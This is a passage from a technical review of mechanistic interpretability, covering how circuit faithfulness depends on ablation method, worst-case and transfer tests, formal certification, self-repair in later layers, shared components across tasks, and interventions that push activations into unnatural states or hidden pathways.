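The IOI circuit's score depended heavily on how the test was run. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads, still at the token positions the circuit specifies, raised the median score to well over 100%. This version of the test best fits the original hypothesis, which was about particular connections at particular positions, but a score that high means the circuit outperforms the network and so does not describe it accurately. Ablating at every position lowered the score. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation also lowered it, although the difference was not statistically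 significant for individual connections. The score was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first, and it rose with the number of reference sentences used to compute the mean for ablation.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full network's. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%.

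The docstring circuit, from a small four-layer model, predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation will describe next. Its discoverers tested whole attention heads with resample ablation. Miller and colleagues tested individual connections instead, and the circuit did worse than in the original test when they used resample ablation but better when they used mean ablation. It also scored poorly when they limited it to the token positions given in its description, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions.

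The third circuit recalls which sport an athlete plays, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 0% with resample ablation, far lower than with mean ablation and below the 33% expected from guessing among the three sports. The corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so resample ablation adds evidence for a wrong answer. This result does not refute the original finding, which came from an attempt to locate where recall happens and was not presented as the full circuit.

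### Failures that an average hides

A circuit can match the network on average but differ greatly from it on individual prompts. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

Wu and colleagues argue that such extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. If the full network's effect on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, they differ by only 0.2, but the score is 2,100%. In GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M, the prompts where the network's effect was smallest tended to have the largest relative errors and the smallest absolute errors. On one prompt, the relative error was 0.27 when the circuit had 31 connections and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. This is a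 convincing explanation of the outliers, but it doesn't explain why the median IOI score changed so much with the type of ablation.

A measure with no such division avoids the problem. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the network's probabilities $P$ for the next token with the circuit's probabilities $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and large if the circuit assigns very little probability to a token to which the network assigns high probability.

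In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used KL divergence to look for a circuit's worst cases among ordinary inputs. For each of three tasks, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the divergence for all million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
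| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the network is certain of the next token and the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of less than one in two million.

Even the average for IOI is therefore poor, which is surprising for a circuit with a score of 87%. One reason is that KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, whereas the logit difference compares only two names, so a circuit can reliably favour "Mary" over "John" and still give both too little probability. The test was also harder than usual because the corrupted sentence could mention a different place and object from the clean one, so the ablated components carried misleading information about those too.

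Many of the worst IOI cases involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers guess that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The dataset contained only eight objects, so untested objects may be as bad or worse. For docstrings, seven of the ten worst cases shared one corrupted prompt with a parameter called "file", which the circuit tended to predict even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. Greater-Than held up much better. The circuit and the network had the same top answer in all ten of its worst cases. These cases were also predictable, combining a clean year such as 94, which leaves few valid completions, with a corrupted year such as 01, which allows nearly all of them.

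### New words and new sentences

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested IOI heads in GPT-2 small on deliberately changed inputs. It patched individual heads at the final token and measured how much of the clean answer each one recovered. One test replaced all the places and objects with new ones. Another changed the sentence frame, as in "After Mary and John arrived at the beach, it was John who handed a card to".

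| Head | Original prompts | New places and objects | New frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Layer 10, head 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | −0.54 | −0.58 | −0.54 |

These are very small changes. With eight names that were not in the original pool, the model still got every prompt right, and its mean logit difference was 3.83, compared with 3.73 originally. Munigety reports that the circuit replicated there too. Ablating single features had much less effect under the new frame, though, even though the features still responded to the right names. Rewording seems to matter little for some larger models as well. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies *judge circuits*, the circuits behind a model's ratings of text, and reports that rewording the instruction changed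 the rediscovered circuit about as much as resampling the data did.

However, patching one head at a time doesn't test whether the whole circuit can replace the network. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the complete IOI circuit on prompts that also repeat Mary's name, and the circuit did better than the full model. In the circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the duplicate token heads. The other paths are ablated, so those heads can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. The full model uses all the same components on these prompts, but it needs ten more connections if "Mary" appears twice and twenty more if it appears three times.

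Rai and colleagues ran a much broader test, using 32 variants of four tasks that differed in complexity, grammar or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, then tested circuits on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

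Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Any shortfall beyond the noise counts as a failure, so some failures may be modest, but others were severe. One task lists objects in boxes ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and asks what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect it. Circuits transferred both ways in all nine sequence completion pairs, but in only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs.

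The IOI result and Munigety's are compatible because the two tests examined different things. Munigety measured what individual heads can do while the rest of the network runs normally. Rai and colleagues kept only the top 5% of connections and ablated the others. A head can do the same job on two kinds of sentence but receive its information through different connections, as happened when Mary's name was repeated. Munigety's result is therefore more relevant to interventions on whole heads, while an intervention on particular connections is more likely to miss some inputs.

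A high score also doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of addition problems and box questions, and the circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks apparently use different mechanisms and the mixed circuit includes both. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by their connection scores before searching. This separated the task variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. In other cases, the circuits found this way were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

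### A small circuit that transfers well

The best evidence that circuits carry over to new inputs comes from subject-verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They built it partly by hand, using sentence openings like "The key to the cabinet", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are".

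They tested sufficiency by copying the circuit's activations from a plural sentence into its singular partner, or the reverse, and measuring how far the model's preference moved towards the other verb. The preference, measured as a difference in log probability, went from +3.48 to −2.29. A complete reversal would have reached −3.48, so the sufficiency is 5.77/6.96 = 83%. They tested necessity by replacing the circuit's activations with averages, which reduced the preference to 0.76, a fall of 78%.

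On three other sentence structures, sufficiency was between 78% and 89%. It was 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, 82% with new subjects and 85% with new verbs. Adding adjectives, opening phrases or a longer distraction left it between 81% and 88%. The one exception was adding an adverb between the second noun and the verb, which cut sufficiency to 42%. Yao and colleagues suggest that some of the neurons may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase.

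The circuit also worked with activations copied between different sentence structures, but activations from simple sentences, with nothing between the subject and the verb, achieved only 53% to 59% when copied into more complex ones.

This seems hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small use almost entirely different connections, but the two studies used different models and tests. Yao and colleagues left the rest of the network running, so their results show that the circuit can control agreement, but not that it is solely responsible for it. Between 14% and 33% of the preference remained after ablation, depending on the sentence structure, and someone trying to remove the behaviour would have to deal with that remainder.

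Transfer is also less useful if a circuit consists of parts that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models. In circuits made of heads and MLP layers, mostly the same components recurred across examples. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second way of scoring components. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. The 18 agreement neurons may belong to a similarly small set of recurring neurons.

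### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

Testing more examples can never rule out a failure on the next one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit $C$ stays close to the full network $G$ on every input in a continuous region $Z$:

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

The region contains every image within a small distance of some chosen images, and $\delta$ is the largest difference in output the researchers accept. They give the network and the circuit the same input and run a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on how far the two outputs can differ anywhere in the region. To find the circuit, they start from the full network and remove a component only if the verifier can still prove that the outputs differ by at most $\delta$ across the region.

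Every circuit this search returns is therefore certified to stay within the limit across the region. When the search checked only sampled inputs, its circuits did so in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons compared with 12.6 on handwritten digits. However, they took about 10 minutes each to find instead of a third of a second, and up to 50 minutes on small colour photographs.

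The method can also certify a circuit for every substitute value that the ablated components could take over a region of inputs. This removes some of the arbitrariness that Miller and colleagues identified. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this certification in 33% to 63% of cases.

So far, the proofs cover only small image networks, and each circuit is certified only around one batch of images. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Language adds another difficulty. Replacing "card" with "necklace" makes more than a tiny numerical change to the input, so a region small enough to verify might contain no other sentence.

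### From templates to open-ended text

Circuits have mostly kept working with new names, nouns and verbs, and with moderate changes to the sentence around them. They have done worse when the change affects what the network must compute or where it must find the information, as with an extra repeated name or a question about a later item in a list. This pattern does not reliably predict failures, though. The necklace failure involved only a change of noun, and nobody seems to have expected an adverb to halve the effect of the agreement circuit.

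Circuits are easier to test on templated prompts than on ordinary text. Every IOI prompt ends where a name should come next, and the circuit's description refers to positions such as the second mention of the subject. In a news article, someone would first have to decide whether the behaviour occurs and which words fill those roles. Most of the tests also need a matched corrupted input and a known wrong answer. Yao and colleagues had to construct the corrupted inputs for their Wikipedia examples by hand, which is one reason there were only 80.

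Random sampling can support a statistical guarantee about a circuit's error, but only for the distribution the samples came from. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that, with 1,282 independent samples from a template, the 96th percentile of error in the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This gives, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the error for 95% of inputs from that template, but no limit for the worst 5% or for templates that weren't sampled.

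One possible solution is to train models that use the same circuit however a task is worded. Wu and colleagues examined models trained to have few nonzero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits, and found that they still used different circuits for different templates. As the weights became sparser, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for different tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same parts for unrelated purposes. For existing models, Wu and colleagues suggest measuring how much circuits overlap between templates before intervening, and trusting the intervention less when the overlap is low.

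## How the rest of the network responds to an intervention

Every test of a circuit changes something inside the network and measures the effect on the output. The size of the change in output may not match the altered part's normal contribution, for three reasons: later components may compensate for the loss, other behaviours may use the same part, and the intervention may put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. Deleting a component could therefore leave the behaviour intact, break something else, or work in testing for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere.

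### Compensation by later layers

Wang and colleagues saw compensation in the original IOI study, where backup name mover heads copied the name after the main ones were removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

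They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, which they calculated by applying the model's final matrix to that output alone. A layer's total effect is the change in the same logit when they ablated the layer and let every later layer respond. They used resample ablation, replacing the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts.

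For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This is surprising because ablation removes the direct effect and may also deprive later layers of information they need, so the total effect should be at least as large.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effects of all the later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the "Hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLP layers, which tend to lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

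In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their size was also quite predictable. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the responses. But on average, they did not fully restore the logit at any layer past the 13th, so the ablations still did some damage.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

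### Self-repair of single heads

Removing a whole attention layer is fairly drastic, and factual recall is only one task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text instead. Their main experiments used a million tokens from The Pile, the text collection behind the Pythia models. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text, then measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They define self-repair as

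$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose an ablation lowers a head's direct effect by 2.0 but lowers the output logit by only 0.6. Self-repair is then −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, which means that the rest of the network made up 70% of the loss. A researcher who looked only at the output would put the head's importance at 0.6 and might leave it out of the circuit.

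Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating many late-layer heads, in models of several sizes and families. As in the Hydra study, the repair was incomplete on average. It also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect, but that effect had no clear relationship to the result of ablating the head.

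Self-repair can also be negative. If a head helps the correct token and ablating it hurts the prediction by more than the head's direct effect, later components are doing worse without its output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, and it is what one would naively expect from removing part of a circuit.

### Where the repair comes from

Some self-repair involves no change in any other head or neuron. Before the final matrix, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head that strongly supports the correct token usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. If the divisor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, a head with nothing downstream except this step has the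 effect

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the direct effect falls by 2.0 and $S/S'$ is 1.05. The first term is 0.75 and the second is −2.10, so the logit falls by 1.35 instead of 2.0, which means rescaling alone offsets 0.65 of the drop.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The figure is rough because the percentages for individual tokens were so extreme that they had to cap them at 0 and 100. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, resample ablation shrank the divisor on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation shrank it on all of them. Zero-ablating a helpful head in the last layer sometimes raised the logit of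 the correct token. This part of self-repair is a side effect of the arithmetic, and researchers can avoid it by holding the divisor fixed during the ablation.

Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components add. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by only 0.3 and the measured self-repair is 0.7. The ablation result of 0.3 is a reasonable estimate of the head's overall contribution, and the direct effect of 1.0 exaggerates it. So self-repair doesn't always mean that an ablation has underestimated a component's contribution.

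A few neurons can do much of this repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the top repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Ablating the same few neurons each time would therefore not be enough to stop the repair.

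The third explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is more speculative. According to this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough estimate of the answer, and many layers each reduce the remaining error. If one head failed to make a correction, the residual stream would still contain the information that it was needed, so a later head could make it.

Backup name movers fit this account well. They also move names in ordinary text, with no ablation, so they aren't only backups. They began to move names on IOI when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the main name movers normally receive. Some heads also contribute less when researchers add a head's own output to its input, as if part of that output signaled that the job was done. But previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair, though the evidence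 is anecdotal. The hypothesis may apply only to jobs that several heads can do independently.

Circuit discovery can tolerate a fair amount of self-repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they should stay near the top of the ranking even if ablation understates their importance by half. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified, especially if the network compensates for some of them more than others.

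Self-repair is a bigger problem for removing a behaviour. It happens within a single run, with no further training, so a deletion may never have its full effect. Repeating the search after the first ablation can reveal components that have become more important, as the backup heads do on IOI. Removing a larger set at once can also work. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, ablating any one complete circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero, so any self-repair was far too weak to preserve the behaviour.

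### Parts that many tasks share

An ablation that removes one behaviour may also remove others. When Li and Subramani ablated circuits of attention heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit, apparently because the circuits share most of their components.

The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. A task's circuit was the set of heads and MLP layers that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its examples. With the main scoring method, EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 when they came from two different scoring methods. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

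Li and Subramani then asked whether the unshared parts were specific to their task. They used a stricter definition of a circuit, keeping only components that appeared for every example. For each pair of tasks, they separately ablated the components shared by both circuits and the components found in only one.

Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing components that belonged to only one circuit generally hurt other tasks about as much as that circuit's own task, or more. Addition was again the exception. Removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so even in this best case the damage to other tasks was considerable.

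MLP layers probably account for much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of them were entire MLP layers. The other three were attention heads with apparently general roles. One attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever words matter for the task. Setting a whole MLP layer to zero disables thousands of neurons, so the damage is unlikely to stay within one task. The result is strong evidence against deleting whole layers, but only weak evidence that smaller interventions can't be confined to one task.

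Smaller interventions can be more specific. Ablating the few neurons that recur across a task's examples reduced accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons did. With a second scoring method, the difference was 26.8 points.

Ablating the IOI neurons left IOI accuracy unchanged, perhaps because that task depends mostly on attention heads. The neurons for the two sets of science questions overlapped noticeably, so removing one ability could harm a closely related one. Neurons look like a better target than layers for removing a single behaviour, but a test on five other tasks can't show that all other abilities are unharmed. Weight edits need the same kind of test for side effects.

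### States that ordinary inputs never produce

Even an intervention on a single neuron or direction can give misleading results if it creates a combination of values that the network never produces by itself. This can easily happen. Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, produces (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

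Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this can happen with any convex region except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also measure it for three common interventions in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first adds the average difference in activations between two conditions, which is often used as a steering vector. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find directions along which patching changes the model's answers in the intended way.

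Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud have to move to match another. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. This divergence doesn't make the earlier findings wrong, as Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence from a kind they call pernicious.

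Divergence is harmless if it makes no difference to the computation in question. Adding $v$ to an activation $h$ has no effect on the output of a weight matrix $W$ if $Wv = 0$, because then $W(h + v) = Wh$. Sometimes the change doesn't affect the output of a larger part of the network, for instance if that output depends only on whether a value is positive and the patch doesn't change the sign. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out by the end of a layer doesn't affect conclusions about the layer's output, but it could affect conclusions about individual neurons inside it.

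Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In one of their examples, a small network answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit and never the third, which computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One natural B input is (0, 0, 1, 0). The third unit's sum for this input is −1, so the unit is inactive. The average difference between A and B inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to this input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sum is now 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the third unit becomes active while the other two stay inactive. The network outputs "A", as the experimenter expected, but through a unit that no natural A input activates.

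A hidden pathway can also cause problems that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third answer, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. After the intervention, the network still answered A when the signal was weak but switched to C when it exceeded 0.75. Without the intervention, no signal below 1 would have produced C. Testing only weak signals would have missed this change.

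One way to reduce the risk is to keep the altered activations closer to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small amount of this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic classifier, it also helped the directions DAS found work on classes outside the training set. But they acknowledge that hidden pathways can still be active when the divergence is smaller.

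### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a particularly clear case of a hidden pathway. It arises when researchers patch along one direction instead of replacing a component's whole activation. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

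This replaces the part of $B$'s activation that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part of $A$'s, and leaves the rest alone.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) for one input and (−1, 0) for another, and the output depends only on the second coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs but is disconnected from the output. Changing the second coordinate would change the output, but that coordinate is dormant because it is zero for both inputs. The component therefore doesn't affect the output for either input.

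We now patch (1, 0) from (−1, 0) along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations have projections of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ on the diagonal, which differ by $-\sqrt{2}$. The patch therefore adds $-\sqrt{2} \cdot (1, 1)/\sqrt{2} = (-1, -1)$, and the result is (0, −1). The original activations differ only in the disconnected coordinate, but patching along the diagonal also changes the second coordinate, which affects the output. Patching along either coordinate alone, or copying the whole activation, would not have changed the output.

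MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each one has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, both in the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after it. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it in IOI.

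| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

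A reduction of 100% means the two names are tied on average. Patching the MLP direction produces almost half that reduction, even though patching the whole layer slightly favors the correct name. Most of the MLP direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed, although that part has no effect when patched alone. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect in the same test, so patching along a direction can find something the model uses.

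Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They consider it implausible that all of those layers represent the information. They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a type of weight edit used to change facts, so such an edit could succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

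### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, agree that this geometry will be common in MLP layers but think "illusion" is the wrong word for it. In the two-dimensional example, one can describe the activation equally well using the two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both then carry the difference between the inputs, and their effects on the output cancel. On this view, the patch shows a real fact about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues discuss this interpretation but find it unlikely that so many layers contain signals that exactly cancel.

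The reply also shows that removing the disconnected part of a direction, meaning the part that the output ignores, is an unreliable test. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion with a small network whose hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$ and whose output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. They treated the third hidden value as the one that genuinely carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. With the disconnected part removed, the same patch changes the output only to 1.8, so it loses 80% of its effect even though both sides consider the direction genuine.

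Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching its whole component avoids this false alarm. In the small network, copying the entire hidden layer changes the output to 5, just as patching the third value does. In GPT-2's MLP, copying the whole layer has almost none of the direction's effect (−8%, compared with 46.7% for the direction). This difference is better evidence of a problem than the drop to 13.5%.

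Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that there is only weak evidence about how often this happens in practice. The MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with roughly 85% for directions that DAS found in one of their own studies. They interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued against relying on how often the answer changes, because several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal. For example, three components that each remove half the logit difference would change the answer together, but none would do so alone. This objection is reasonable, but a researcher who required a high rate of changed answers would still have rejected this MLP direction.

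Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction that only has to turn one answer into another can easily overfit, so they recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which Geiger co-authored, retains the claim that dormant pathways should be common in practice.

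What we call the MLP direction matters less for editing, since the patch does not show that the layer is a good place to remove the behaviour.

### Detecting the right answer from the wrong mechanism

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions rely on a hidden pathway, so there are no known answers for testing a detector. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways in four existing models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to continue openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

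Each planted unit activates only if its input exceeds its highest value on any test prompt by a margin, so the pathways have no effect until someone intervenes. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions and compared the model's answers with the pathways switched on and off. An intervention counted as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only when the pathways were on.

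Measuring how far the altered activation is from natural ones detected these cases poorly. Liu and Chen rated each detector by the probability that it gives a wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. The wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change to the activation change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

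Their own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the intervention. For each answer, they record the range of every later MLP neuron across natural runs that give that answer. They then repeat the intervention while holding each neuron within its range, and measure how much of the decision disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

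$LD$ is the logit difference between the two answers after the intervention, and $LD_{\text{clamped}}$ is the same difference with the neurons held in range. If $LD$ is 3, $LD_{\text{clamped}}$ is −1 and a typical natural difference is 4, HPC is (3 − (−1))/4 = 1. This means that neuron values outside their natural ranges changed the logit difference by as much as a typical natural difference. Harmless divergence gives a score of zero because it doesn't change any later activity.

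HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on pathways that push individual neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen regard this as little more than a sanity check, since the method reverses almost exactly what those pathways do. The harder test used a pathway spread over 128 neurons, each within its natural range, so that only the combination was unusual. HPC scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on this test in the three larger models. A variant that first moves the later activity towards similar natural examples raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but it remained near chance on the pronoun task in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Detecting unusual combinations of normal values is still unsolved.

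The benchmark also shows that an optimiser can rely heavily on a hidden pathway when one is available. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more detectable kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes came mostly from the planted units. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they prevented DAS from using the model's genuine signal, it succeeded less often, but even with the penalty, at least 92% of the remaining pronoun successes relied on planted pathways.

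These results show that optimised interventions can exploit hidden pathways, but they don't show that ordinary models contain many of them. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had an HPC score above 1. Liu and Chen also ran DAS in Pythia-6.9B with its most obvious directions excluded, and none of the 2,232 successes with the lightest exclusion scored above 1. This supports Wu, Geiger and colleagues' view that success in an unexpected place can mean the genuine signal is spread over many directions.

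In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on subject-verb agreement had a score above 1 with the same light exclusion. These are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, partly because self-repair complicates the measurement. Holding neurons within their ranges is itself an intervention, and later layers may respond to it.

The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about neurons that leave their normal range. When Liu and Chen applied the same cut-off to the planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range.

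## Whether learned features are stable enough to act on

One way to weaken or delete a concept inside a model is to target a feature instead of a head or a layer. Many features now come from sparse autoencoders, which are trained networks, so a feature depends partly on how the autoencoder's training happened to go. An edit based on that feature may too.

### Why many dictionaries fit the same activations

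The standard training objective adds a sparsity penalty to the error between an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1\big]$$

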